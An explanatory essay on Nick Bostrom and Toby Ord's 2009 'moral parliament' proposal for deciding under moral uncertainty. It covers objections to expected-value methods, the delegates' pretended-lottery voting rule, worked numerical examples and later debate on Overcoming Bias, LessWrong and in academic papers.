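# Nick Bostrom's 2009 moral parliament proposal, made with Toby Ord

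## The problem: how to act when unsure which moral theory is true

The moral parliament is a proposal for how to act when you do not know which moral theory is true. Nick Bostrom (2009) described it in *Moral uncertainty*, a short post of 1 January on the blog Overcoming Bias. You imagine a parliament whose delegates represent the moral theories you find credible, with more delegates for the more probable theories. The delegates bargain and vote, under a slightly odd voting rule, and you do what they decide. Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, presented the idea as unfinished work with his colleague Toby Ord, a moral philosopher.

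Philosophers call this problem moral uncertainty, which differs from uncertainty about facts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrate factual uncertainty with Alice, who packs waterproofs for a day that turns out dry. In one sense her decision was wrong, because she carried bulky gear for nothing. In another sense it may have been right, given how likely rain looked and how much she dislikes getting wet. Someone deciding whether to eat meat, by contrast, might know every relevant fact about farms and pigs and still not know whether eating meat is wrong, because they do not know which fundamental account of right and wrong is correct. They might have 60% credence in one theory, meaning they assign a 60% probability to its being true, and 40% credence in another that forbids what the first requires. The problem is how they should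 act in that case.

Some philosophers think the question has only a trivial answer. Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden have argued that you should do what the true theory requires, whatever your credences, even if uncertainty about facts such as the weather does change what you should do. Bostrom did not take up that dispute. He observed that people seem overconfident about their moral beliefs, and asked how someone who admits to being unsure should reason. Newberry and Ord write in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) that work on the question flourished among Catholic theologians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but that the question then received no serious treatment until the end of the twentieth.

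### Why expected utility does not settle it

Expected utility theory is a standard method for handling uncertainty about facts. You list the possible outcomes of each act, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. Bostrom gave two reasons why you cannot simply do the same when you are unsure which moral theory is true.

The first reason is that, according to many moral theories, you should not always maximise expected utility. For example, people who accept a rule against ever eating pork usually mean that it is forbidden, not that it has a large negative value that a large enough benefit could outweigh. Bostrom spent only a sentence on this reason, and a defender of expected utility has a decent reply. The rule is about eating pork, not about what to do when you are unsure whether the rule is true, so you could still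 maximise expected utility when deciding under that uncertainty. But you would first have to put a number on the prohibition. Ten years later, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still called this "awkward", and they had to assume that every theory in their model obeys the axioms of expected utility theory wherever facts are uncertain.

Bostrom's second reason holds even if you consider only consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their outcomes. In his example, you have X% credence in total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and (100−X)% in average utilitarianism, which ranks them by happiness per person. An act would add 5 units to total happiness but lower average happiness by 2. For which values of X should you do it?

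Creating a new person who is happy, but less happy than everyone else, can raise total happiness while lowering the average. Suppose four people exist, each with 15 units of happiness, and the act creates a fifth with 5. The total rises from 60 to 65, but the average falls from 15 to 13.

If p is the credence in total utilitarianism (X/100), the naive calculation gives the act an expected value of 5p − 2(1 − p), which is positive whenever p exceeds 2/7, or about 28.6%. This calculation assumes that a one-unit change in the average matters exactly as much as a one-unit change in the total, which neither theory justifies. If one unit of average happiness matters as much as k units of total happiness, the act has positive expected value only if 5p is greater than 2k(1 − p), which means that p must exceed 2k/(5 + 2k).

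| Exchange rate k | Credence in total utilitarianism needed to favour the act |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 3.8% |
| 1 | more than 28.6% |
| 4 | more than 61.5% |
| 5 | more than 66.7% |
| 100 | more than 97.6% |

So someone with 50% credence in each theory should create the fifth person if k is 1 but not if k is 4. Multiplying the average by the number of people still leaves the rate unsettled, because one could count either the four people who exist before the act or the five who exist after it.

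It is hard to see how a closer reading of the two theories could turn up the right value of k. A total utilitarian can measure the sum in units or in thousandths of a unit and still rank every act the same way, and an average utilitarian can do the same with the mean. Each theory settles comparisons only within itself (a fall of 4 in the average is twice as bad as a fall of 2). Both theories deal in happiness, but even if we know how to measure it, we still need to know how much a unit of happiness in the sum matters, if total utilitarianism is true, compared with how much a unit in the mean matters, if average utilitarianism is true. Philosophers call this an intertheoretic comparison.

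Choosing the rate arbitrarily also causes problems. If k is 100, average utilitarianism gets a lot of weight. But suppose the act creates a million people with 5 units each instead of one. Total happiness rises by 5 million, while the average falls by at most 10, from 15 towards 5, which counts as a loss of only 1,000 at this rate. The act then has higher expected value for anyone with more than about 0.02% credence in total utilitarianism. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, find the same tendency in general. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value tends to favour the option that is best on the total view, even if your credence in that view is low. You could avoid the result in this example by letting k grow with the population, but the verdict would then depend on that rule, which neither theory contains.

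These two theories are closely related, and both assign numerical values. Bostrom also listed deontological theories (which centre on duties and prohibitions), contractarian theories and virtue ethics, and suggested that one might even add views about the nature of morality itself, such as relativism or the error theory, which holds that all moral claims are false. For most of these, it is unclear what numbers would go into the sum.

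### Two rival methods

The simplest approach is to follow your favourite theory, which means acting on the theory you have most credence in and ignoring the rest. This requires no comparison between theories. Newberry and Ord apply the method to a diner called Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Kira has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates such as pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in an absolute rule against pork. Kira would enjoy the pie most, so the human-only theory permits only the pie. Because Kira has most credence in that theory, the method requires ordering the pie, even though all the other theories forbid it and, by Kira's own credences, the choice is 60% likely to be wrong.

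Defenders of the method might accept that, but the standard objection is about how to count theories. Suppose you have 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in ethical egoism, the theory that you should pursue only your own interest. If you divide the 90% equally among ten varieties of utilitarianism, each has 9%, and egoism becomes your favourite theory. You may then have to perform an act you are 90% sure is impermissible, even though you are 90% sure that an available alternative is permissible, only because you counted the varieties of utilitarianism separately. Without a rule for telling theories apart, the method gives no definite instruction. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of the method, have proposed such a rule, but Newberry and Ord think it has problems.

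Following your favourite theory also means ignoring how much is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine having 51% credence in a theory on which one act is slightly better than another, and 49% in a theory on which it is enormously worse. You would still choose that act, which many people find troubling. The second rival, maximising expected choiceworthiness, addresses this worry. You score each option under each theory, weight the scores by your credence in each theory, and choose the option with the highest total. Kira would probably choose the lentil curry, since the pleasure lost by skipping the pie is small and the wrong of eating pig or clam, if it is a wrong, is much larger. Newberry and Ord in effect hedge too, because the story doesn't give the scores needed for a calculation.

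This is the same sum as in the total and average example, and it needs the same exchange rates. For instance, we would have to say how bad it is to break an absolute prohibition on pork, measured in units of diners' welfare. No method for answering such questions is widely accepted, and philosophers disagree about whether they have answers even in principle. Some proposals rescale the theories' scores so that each theory has equal influence, for instance by giving every theory's scores the same variance, but Newberry and Ord warn that rescaling can conflict with principles of rational choice.

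The other standard objection is fanaticism, where a theory with tiny credence dominates a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. If you give that theory one chance in a thousand of being true, a car journey that kills 2,000 insects counts, in expectation, as two human killings, and you should probably stop driving. Yet hardly anyone who is 99.9% sure the theory is false thinks they should live by it.

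It is difficult to avoid both sets of objections at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point to a tension between wanting a method that responds to the stakes and wanting one that doesn't need intertheoretic comparisons, since "the stakes are higher on this theory than on that one" sounds like such a comparison. A parliament is attractive because bargaining might ease this tension. Delegates could give way on issues that matter little to them in return for support on issues that matter a lot, and nobody would have to measure different theories' concerns on a common scale.

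Bostrom did not name either rival in the 2009 post, but he clearly had the first in mind when he warned against the "dangerous and unstable extremism" of letting your current favourite theory dictate everything. He also wrote that he and Ord had arguments against a few possible solutions, but he did not identify the solutions or give the arguments, presumably because they were meant for the paper.

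### From a suggestion in 2006 to a report in 2021

According to Newberry and Ord, Bostrom first suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Ord's involvement makes this good evidence, though the account was written fifteen years later. He and Bostrom were already working together in 2006, when they published *The Reversal Test*, a paper on status quo bias in ethics. In the 2009 post, Bostrom used "we" throughout his account of the model and said he and Ord were working on a paper about moral uncertainty. They had tricks that worked in a few special cases, but beyond those the best they had was "a kind of metaphor". It seemed roughly right to them, though they did not think it literally correct and it left a good deal undetermined.

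The idea was originally Bostrom's, and Ord developed it with him from early on. Neither the post nor the later report contains more detail about who contributed what, so it is not possible to tell, for example, whether Bostrom or Ord thought of the voting rule.

The post circulated widely, but the paper did not follow. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki chronology, lists the post and says the paper seemed to be unpublished as of 2018. In September 2019, Richard Ngo (2019) posted *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* on a forum for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ngo wrote that people in those circles mentioned the concept a lot, and was surprised to find no papers developing it. The blog post was still the most cited source. Someone replied the next day that others had noticed the gap too, and that Greaves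 and Cotton-Barratt had a paper under review.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had finished that paper as a preprint the month before, and it came out in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024 as *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Its abstract begins from the suggestion by "Nick Bostrom and others" that deciding under moral uncertainty resembles parliamentary decision-making. In 2021, between the preprint and the published version, the Future of Humanity Institute issued the report by Toby Newberry and Ord, who wrote that nobody had until then set the idea down in a formal context. Whether they were first depends on whether the idea has to include a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had a mathematical model two years earlier, but the players who bargain in it are the theories themselves, with no delegates or votes, while Newberry and Ord kept the parliament.

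There is no sign that the joint paper by Bostrom and Ord was ever published. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, in a version that runs to 2025, lists only one paper with Ord, *The Reversal Test*. Ord's publication list, *Research*, includes the 2021 report and a 2020 book on moral uncertainty with William MacAskill and Krister Bykvist, but nothing on the subject with Bostrom. A draft may well have existed, and some of it may have gone into the report, but neither list settles that.

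## How the parliament decides: delegates, bargaining and pretended chances

You start with a set of mutually exclusive moral theories and assign each a credence. Bostrom did not explain why the theories have to be mutually exclusive, but otherwise you could count the same credence twice, for instance by listing both utilitarianism and one of its varieties, total utilitarianism.

You then give each theory delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The simplest arrangement, as Newberry and Ord describe it, is one delegate per percentage point, which would give Kira the diner a parliament of 100. If your credences include fractions of a percent, you need a bigger parliament. Delegates vote individually, so it makes no difference whether utilitarianism has 90 delegates or ten varieties of it have 9 each, as long as the varieties agree about the decision.

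Next the delegates bargain, offering support on one issue in return for support on another. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* shows how such trades can benefit both sides, although in Lloyd's model the theories' representatives own resources instead of casting votes. In Lloyd's example, someone with 50% credence in each of two theories has 100 units of money to spend now, on D or E, and another 100 to spend later, on E or F. Each unit is worth 10 if spent on D, 2 on E and 1 on F according to the first theory, and 1, 2 and 10 according to the second. If each representative controls half the money at both stages and spends it on the better of the two available options, half of the total goes to E, and each representative scores the result at 750. If they agree to spend the first 100 on D and the second 100 on F, both score it at 1,100.

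Finally the delegates vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Bostrom added in a comment that we know enough about real parliaments to say something about how this one would behave, for example that views with more delegates tend to have more influence.

### A lottery that only the delegates believe in

Under plurality voting, 51 delegates out of 100 could settle every question by voting together. Nobody would then need the other 49 votes, so nobody would offer anything for them. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) note in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* that a party in a real assembly can likewise hold 49% of the seats and have no influence on decisions.

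In Bostrom and Ord's "extra trick", the delegates falsely believe that the parliament chooses at random, with each option's chance of passing equal to its share of the votes, so that 24 votes out of 100 give a 24% chance. In fact the parliament always takes the option with the most votes (plurality voting), but the delegates never learn this, so they bargain and vote as if the rule were proportional chances voting.

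Bostrom had the delegates believe in a lottery to remove what he called the "artificial 50% threshold", which gives a majority bloc absolute power. To the delegates, each vote seems to add one percentage point to an option's chance of being chosen, whoever casts it. He did not propose a real lottery because he wanted to avoid the drawbacks of randomising.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, have an example that shows what the belief does. Floodwater threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another. You can block either shaft, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others, or you can block neither, in which case some of both survive. On one moral view all the animals count equally, and on the other a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. The example assigns these scores:

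| Option | All animals count equally | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |

In the original case you are evenly torn between the two views. Suppose instead that the equal-status view has 51 delegates and the other view 49. If both groups believe in the lottery and vote for their favourites, the 51 expect 0.51 × 20 + 0.49 × 10 = 15.1, and the 49 expect 7.45. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 to the 51 and 8 to the 49, so both groups do better by agreeing on it. Had the 51 known the real rule, they would have voted to save the canaries and got 20.

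The deal has to be binding. If the 51 vote to block neither shaft and the 49 then break their promise and vote for the giraffes, the 51 expect only 13.06, while the 49 expect 8.98, more than the 8 they get by keeping it. Heitzig and colleagues find a general version of this problem in lotteries over ballots, where a voter who moves to a compromise gives up some chance of their favourite option with no assurance that anyone else will move. They propose letting voters make their support conditional on other people's. Bostrom's model requires delegates to keep their promises, but he didn't say whether they can break them.

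Newberry and Ord point out that a real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost every delegate rejects, a drawback Bostrom didn't spell out. Kaczmarek and two colleagues give an example in which you have 10% credence in a theory that requires you to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. No compromise is available, so a real lottery would have you kill the man one time in ten. One of the three finds that plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They don't choose between a real lottery and a version of Bostrom's device, in which the delegates bargain as if there were a lottery and you then take the option it would be most likely to pick.

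Newberry and Ord respond to the charge that this second version is ad hoc by saying that a theory of how to act under moral uncertainty is supposed to recommend a definite act, and a lottery doesn't. That is a fair reason for dropping the lottery at the end, but it doesn't explain why the delegates should believe beforehand that there will be one. The only justification for that seems to be that it produces better bargains. Newberry and Ord accept that real members of parliament would eventually notice the deception, but say we can stipulate that these delegates don't, since they are imaginary.

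### The 90% egoist

Bostrom gave the example of someone who has 90% credence in moral egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. This person's parliament would mostly do what the egoists want but make concessions on the issues that utilitarians consider especially important. The person might give part of their income to research on existential risks, such as human extinction, and otherwise live completely selfishly.

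Bostrom gave no numbers, so these are only an illustration. A donation is worth 100 to the utilitarians and −5 to the egoists. On each of 20 other motions, getting their way is worth 10 to the egoists and 1 to the utilitarians. The utilitarians offer to concede all 20 in return for the donation.

Without a deal, the delegates think the donation has a 10% chance of passing and the egoists have a 90% chance of winning each of the other motions. With the deal, all of these outcomes become certain. The egoists gain an extra 10% chance on 20 motions worth 10 each, or 20 in total, and lose 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on the donation, so their expected net gain is 15.5. The utilitarians gain 90 on the donation and give up 2 on the other motions, which leaves them 88 ahead, so both sides accept.

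| | No deal, as the delegates expect it | Deal | No deal, as it would really turn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoists | 179.5 | 195 | 200 |
| Utilitarians | 12 | 100 | 0 |

In the last column, the egoists have 90 votes and would have won all 21 motions anyway, so they gave up 5 in concessions that gained them nothing. If plurality voting had been announced openly, they would have had no reason to trade and the utilitarians would have ended up with nothing. The utilitarians' influence here comes entirely from the egoists' false belief about how votes are decided. The device cheats the egoists only if 90% credence entitles them to 100% of the decisions, which Bostrom wanted to deny.

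This influence shrinks as credence in utilitarianism falls. If q is that credence, the concessions seem to be worth 200q to the egoists, while the donation seems to cost them 5(1 − q), so the trade goes through only when q is above about 2.4%. The utilitarians would not gain influence if the donation were worth a million to them instead of 100, because they would still have the same ten votes to offer and the egoists' calculation would not change. This is how the model resists fanaticism and why nobody has to convert utilitarian units into egoist ones.

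The numbers don't determine how big the donation should be. If its value and cost both scale with its size, any donation larger than 12% of the full amount leaves both sides better off than they expect to be without a deal. Bostrom gave no rule for choosing among these bargains and specified only "some portion of their income".

One of the two advantages Bostrom claimed for the model is that it avoids the extremism of following a single favourite theory, which in this case would mean never giving anything away. He presumably called that extremism unstable because a small shift in credence can change which theory is your favourite and so change your whole way of life. In the parliament, the same shift moves only a few seats. This only partly solves the problem, because if the delegates vote between two options without having made a deal, the actual result still flips when one side passes 50%.

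The model's other advantage is that it allows the "aggressive pursuit" of unusual, high-leverage projects, provided they don't infringe too much on what other major theories treat as centrally important. In the example, the egoists' limit is a donation that leaves them about 22 worse off, since 0.9 × 22.2 is roughly the 20 they gain elsewhere. They would reject one that left them 50 worse off, however much good it did. Existential risk research suits the model well because, on these assumptions, it takes little from the egoists and is enormously valuable to the utilitarians. A utilitarian demand that the person give away nearly everything would fail.

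### Harras's split vote

A commenter called Harras found a case where the false belief does damage, and presented it as a dilemma. If the delegates know the real rule, a majority has absolute power. If they don't, they can't tell when they need to join forces.

Suppose four theories have 19% credence each, and each favours a different option, A1 to A4. All four imply that the differences between these options are tiny and that another option, X, is terrible. A fifth theory, with 24% credence, favours X. (Harras stated the case without percentages.) If each delegate votes for their favourite, X wins with 24 votes against 19 for each of the others, and you do something that you are 76% sure is terrible.

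As far as the 76 delegates can tell, combining their votes gains them nothing overall, because X has a 24% chance however they divide those votes. Suppose each theory gives its own favourite a score of 100, the other three A options 99, and X 0. When the four groups vote separately, each expects 0.19 × 100 + 0.57 × 99 = 75.43. If all 76 delegates back A1, its original supporters expect 76, but the other three groups expect only 75.24, slightly less than before. If they draw lots to decide which option to back, each group again expects 75.43. Under the real rule, combining would raise each group's score from 0 to at least 99.

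The case also raises the problem of how to count theories again. In Lloyd's example, 98 theories with 1% credence each rank one act best and another worst, while a single theory with 2% credence ranks them the other way round. The parliament correctly chooses the first act, by 98 votes to 2. But if the 98 theories favour 98 slightly different versions of that act, the parliament chooses the act that the 2% theory ranks best, as would someone who follows the theory they find most credible.

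A 2014 LessWrong thread, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, reposted the objection. One reply was that the problem disappears if the delegates only vote between two options at a time. This works against X, which loses to each of the other four options by 76 to 24. But votes between two options can form a cycle. Newberry and Ord give the standard example, in which a third of the delegates rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. If the delegates vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the result depends on which pair they vote on first, and Bostrom had no rule for choosing the order.

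The same reply suggested approval voting for choices among more than two options. Each delegate may vote for as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. If the four groups approve all of A1 to A4, each of these gets 76 approvals and X gets 24. Whether they would do so depends on what lottery they now believe in, and the reply didn't specify one. Suppose they think that an option's chance equals its share of all the approvals. Approving all four then cuts X's apparent chance from 24% to 24 in 328, or about 7%, which gives them a good reason to do it. But influence would no longer be proportional to credence. With ten near-identical options instead of four, X's apparent chance would fall to about 3%, although its supporters would still hold 24% of the seats.

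You could keep X at 24% by having the delegates believe in a different lottery, which draws a single ballot and picks the option on it with the most approvals overall. Heitzig and colleagues point out that this rule rewards free riding. If the other three groups approve all four A options, the supporters of A2 do best to approve A2 alone, which then has 76 approvals to the others' 57. Each of the four groups has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, every A option is back to 19 approvals and X wins again.

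Another suggestion in the thread handles the example better. The delegates vote in rounds, and the option with the fewest votes drops out each time. They forget each round when it ends, so they always believe that the current vote is the only one. As the A options drop out, their supporters move to the ones that remain, and X loses in the last round at the latest, by 76 to 24. One drawback is that this method adds a second stipulation, amnesia, to the delegates' ignorance. Another is that it can eliminate compromises, because an option that is everyone's second choice gets no votes in the first round and drops out unless the delegates have already agreed to back it.

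Someone else, commenting under Bostrom's post, had assumed that the delegates would vote on whole policies, including "pick one of A1 to A4 at random". All 76 could vote for that, but each group would expect 0.76 × 99.25 = 75.43 from it, the same as from voting separately, so the delegates still have no reason to prefer it.

Newberry and Ord kept the pretended chances in 2021 without discussing the split vote. They rely on bargaining, which could help in Harras's case. The 76 delegates think they face a 24% chance of something terrible, so they should be willing to offer X's supporters many votes on other motions in exchange for choosing something else. This works only if there are other motions and X's supporters care enough about them.

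The example of Kira's dinner has the same weakness. Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to settle on the lentil curry, because most delegates object strongly to the pork pie and none object strongly to the curry. But suppose the 10 delegates for the theory that counts all animals vote for the curry, and so do the 20 for the rule against pork, who don't mind which of the other dishes Kira orders. Without a deal, the pie wins with 40 votes to 30 each for the linguine and the curry, even though 60 delegates think it is wrong to order the pie. The 30 who want linguine could prevent this by switching to the curry, but they believe the pie would have a 40% chance either way. The 40 who want the pie rank the curry last, so to back it they would need something in return on a motion unrelated to dinner.

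## Why not simply maximise expected value? Hanson, Wei Dai and Ord's answer

Robin Hanson, the economist who founded Overcoming Bias, commented under the post that you should handle moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility. Bostrom replied that many ethical systems don't fit that framework, so it is hard to see how to combine them. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the sister site LessWrong, summarised the exchange this way a year later.

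Another commenter, Tim, thought the moral systems could all fit the expected-value approach, because any morality that a computer could follow can be written as a utility function. Bostrom replied with the example of Kantianism. If you represent its ban on lying by giving every lie an infinitely negative score, even 0.01% credence in Kantianism outweighs every finite utilitarian view, even if you are virtually certain that one of those views is true. Bostrom also doubted that the infinite score would capture the structure of Kant's theory. A finite penalty would avoid the first problem, but Tim offered no way to choose its size, and he called it "an illegal operation" to combine scores from different utility functions.

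Bostrom conceded to Hanson that there is a more general question about what to do when you are unsure which decision theory is right. He compared this situation to the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea because they can never put it in dry dock. You can always doubt the framework you are using to handle doubt. Bostrom planned to begin with the narrower problem of moral uncertainty and perhaps extend the same method later, for instance to trade-offs between morality and self-interest.

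### Wei Dai's test case

In January 2010 Wei Dai proposed a case that seemed to remove Bostrom's obstacle. You are certain that you should maximise your own utility, and unsure only how it depends on your resources. You have 99% credence that it grows with the logarithm of your resources and 1% that it grows with their square root. Multiplying your resources by a million adds a fixed amount to the logarithm but multiplies the square root by a thousand.

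Wei Dai measured resources in bits of negentropy, roughly a physical system's capacity to do useful work. In his example, the universe holds 10^120 bits and the solar system 10^77. There is a 1% chance of a singleton, a single power that controls the future. If one arises, the outcome is as good for you as a one in 5 billion chance of controlling the whole universe. Otherwise you get one five-billionth of the solar system. Project A raises the chance of a singleton from 1% to 1.001%, and project B makes your share of the solar system a million times larger if no singleton arises. Wei Dai chose the numbers to favour B.

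With logarithms to base 10, the expected utilities are:

| | Project A | Project B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm (99% credence) | 66.63 | 72.57 | B ahead by 5.94 |
| Square root (1% credence) | 2.002 × 10^48 | 2.000 × 10^48 | A ahead by 2 × 10^45 |
| Sum weighted by credence | 2.002 × 10^46 | 2.000 × 10^46 | A ahead by 2 × 10^43 |

On the logarithmic view, project B adds 6 to your utility in the 99% of cases without a singleton, an expected gain of 5.94. On the square-root view, controlling the universe is worth 10^60, so a one in 5 billion chance of it is worth 2 × 10^50. Project A adds a hundred-thousandth of that. Even multiplied by a credence of 1%, this is far larger than any possible gain on the logarithmic view. The parliament, however, has 99 delegates for B and one for A, and Wei Dai thought the details of the negotiation would hardly matter with such a large majority.

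A would still have the higher expected value if your credence in the square root were as low as about 3 × 10^−45. Wei Dai also wrote that A would win if it raised the chance of a singleton by only 10^−30, but this is a mistake. Project B also adds value on the square-root view, about 4 × 10^36, and A does better on that view only if it raises the chance by more than about 2 × 10^−14. Below that, both kinds of delegate would prefer B. The figure in the example is 10^−5, so A still wins. This result was awkward for Hanson, who thought that people pay too much attention to singletons but recommended a method that seemed to imply you should work on little else.

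Several commenters objected that no world government would ever hand the universe to someone drawn at random. Wei Dai replied that the lottery was only a lower bound, since a singleton that found no better way to merge everyone's values could still draw lots, and equal shares would probably suit people better. With equal shares, the square-root view still favours A and the logarithmic view still favours B.

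In one commenter's simplified example, you are 99.9% sure that act A is worth nothing and 0.1% sure that it is worth a million, while act B is certainly worth 1. The expected value of A is 1,000, and the commenter thought it would look silly not to choose it. Wei Dai found choosing A "not quite intuitive either", especially with more extreme numbers. Another commenter compared Hanson's method to taking a mean and the parliament to taking a median. A mean uses more of the information, but one improbable outlier can move it a long way. This commenter leaned towards the more cautious method with about 80% confidence.

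A further comment raised a more serious problem: the example gives no way to scale the two utility functions against each other. If you scale them to assign the same gain to having twice your ordinary share of the solar system, Project A still wins, by about 3 billion to 6 after weighting by credence. But if you score each project by the fraction it adds to the utility of controlling the universe, A adds only 2 × 10^−15 on the square-root view, while B adds about 5% on the logarithmic view, and B wins easily. So restricting the case to one kind of theory did not by itself determine how to scale the two functions.

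### "Simply multiply it out"

Ord replied in the thread that Wei Dai had drawn the wrong contrast. He and Bostrom had always been tempted to treat moral uncertainty exactly like uncertainty about facts, as far as they could. They considered other methods only because some comparisons between theories seem ill-defined, such as how much happiness under utilitarianism matters as much as a broken promise under Kantianism. In Wei Dai's example they "would simply multiply it out", as Hanson would.

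Ord also said that they did not think bargaining, voting or a market was a very plausible candidate for the uniquely correct answer. They saw such a method as a way to get the hard cases "mostly right instead of remaining silent about them". This makes the parliament a fallback for theories that share no scale. It therefore offers less protection against fanaticism than the 2009 post might suggest, because wherever a common scale exists, Ord would accept the expected-value calculation even if a theory with very little credence decides the result. The insect theory that Newberry and Ord later described seems to share a scale with ordinary views about killing, so on Ord's 2010 view you would apparently have to follow the calculation and stop driving.

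Ord also said that bargaining would not give the result Wei Dai described. Simple majority rule doesn't work, because with two theories it always follows the one with more credence. He and Bostrom would prefer a random dictator, where one delegate drawn by lot decides, or else bargaining that also covers future decisions, or even all conceivable ones. The random dictator would give A a 1% chance of deciding, but through a real lottery, which the 2009 post had tried to avoid.

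Bargaining over future decisions would let the square-root delegate give way on most of them to win this one. How many concessions it would take depends on the delegates' beliefs. If they believe the pretended chances are real, the other 99 think they already have a 99% chance of getting B, so by conceding A they would lose 99% of what B is worth to them. The lone delegate's vote on a later motion would raise their chance of winning it by only one percentage point. They would therefore want concessions on at least 99 later decisions that matter as much to them as this one, which is a lot to ask, though perhaps not over a lifetime.

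Wei Dai answered that the example assumed a single decision, in which case the rule in Bostrom's post is certain to pick B. That is correct for the rule as written. Wei Dai added that if credence in the square root were 10^−10, its representative would have very little chance of offering enough, yet the sum would still be higher for A. By the same arithmetic as before, the representative would have to offer about 10 billion later decisions. So a longer agenda reduces the difference between the two methods but doesn't eliminate it.

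Wei Dai was keener on bargaining than Ord was, and thought it might be the canonical way to merge different values, if not different moral philosophies. Ord and Bostrom would maximise expected value where possible. Ord said that if you could do this but don't, someone can usually find an example where your behaviour looks wrong. For instance, you might be open to a value pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave you worse off.

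Wei Dai doubted that this would happen to a parliament, since the delegates would see it coming and choose differently. But if their votes form a cycle and they decide on one swap at a time, they might still pay a small fee to move from A to C, then C to B, then B back to A. They can refuse to start if they can make a binding agreement about the whole series. Another commenter on LessWrong guessed that the parliament would break the axioms of expected utility theory, and that it might not even choose consistently between the same two options. The commenter argued in its favour that you can treat each theory as a black box that outputs decisions, without knowing its utility function.

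Wei Dai also replied that if value pumps are a reason to multiply when you can, they seem to be a reason to use expected utility everywhere and throw out the moral philosophies that don't fit. Ord did not answer this in the thread. A defender could say that the theories do in fact lack a common scale and that you can't discard a theory just because it is inconvenient, but this leaves the parliament open to whatever value pumps exist.

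Ord also found the example strange because negentropy, like money, is useful but probably not good in itself. If you don't know how much good either would do you, you are uncertain about a fact. Wei Dai replied that what you would do with the negentropy depends on what you value, which you don't know. Ord seems right about an egoist who knows what a good life is and is unsure only how much resources would help them live one. Wei Dai's answer is better for someone who is unsure what makes a life good, but the two utility functions may again lack a common scale, in which case you can't simply multiply utilities by probabilities.

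### Who would pay for moral inquiry?

Another objection in the same thread was that the delegates would have no reason to find out which theory is true. Learning about morality is like pressing a button that randomly gives some delegates more votes and others fewer, because if your credences are coherent, you cannot expect evidence to move them in a particular direction. If you expected it to, you should have moved them already. No delegate can therefore expect to gain votes, so none would devote much to inquiry, even though working out what is right seems very valuable.

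Suppose you have 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another, and a year of study would point to the true one with 80% probability, whichever it is. If the study favours the first theory, your credence in it rises to about 86%. If it favours the second, your credence in the first falls to about 27%. The average of these, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 60%. If acting on the true theory is worth 10 and acting on the false one is worth nothing, the study raises your expected score from 6 to 8, so someone maximising expected value would give up as much as 2 for it. Delegates who believe in the pretended chances and care only about their average number of seats would give up nothing. If they knew the real rule, the larger group would even oppose the study, because the study would give that group a 44% chance of losing its majority.

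The proposed repair is for each delegate to make predictions as if its own theory were true.

| | Seats now | Average after study, by your own credences | Average after study, as its own delegates predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 60 | 60 | 74 |
| Second theory | 40 | 40 | 61 |

Both groups now expect to gain, so both vote for the study. One reader worried that this amounts to deciding the conclusion in advance. The proposer answered that the delegates could not read every result as support for their own side. They would only predict different results, as people with different beliefs normally do. Someone else objected that you can't expect your own assessment to change in a known direction, and the answer was that you can expect someone else's to. Here the delegates' beliefs differ from those of the person whose parliament it is.

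The repair gives the delegates a motive, and it is less contrived than the belief in a lottery, because a delegate for a theory might well reason as if that theory were true. But it doesn't show that they would give up the right amount for the study. The seats they each expect to hold add up to 135, when there are only 100, and what they would give up depends on how much they want seats, which may have little to do with the 2 units the study is worth to you. A commenter under Bostrom's original post had doubted that credences in moral theories could change at all, calling the prior "effectively immutable". If that were true, there would be no point in giving anything up for moral inquiry under any method.

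### Reception

An archived copy of Bostrom's post shows 71 comments and a rating of +20. In March 2012, someone posted a link to it on LessWrong, hoping that readers could improve on the model three years later. That link post ended with a rating of −5 and eight comments. The rating is poor evidence of what people thought of the model, because the complaint in the thread was about posting an old link with no summary. One commenter did criticise the model itself, saying that it could fail to choose an option that all the theories prefer, and that irrelevant details, such as the colour of the parliament's paper, could affect the outcome. The commenter gave no worked example, but the second point is presumably that options differing only in such a detail could split the vote.

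The writer of that reply was looking for a better method with Will Crouch, among others. Crouch introduced himself on LessWrong in 2012 as an Oxford doctoral student working on whether expected utility theory can apply to moral uncertainty, and said that it can, though with difficulty. A reader asked what he thought of the parliamentary model. LessWrong lists both his introduction and his answer in *All of wdmacaskill's Comments + Replies*, so Crouch is the philosopher now known as William MacAskill.

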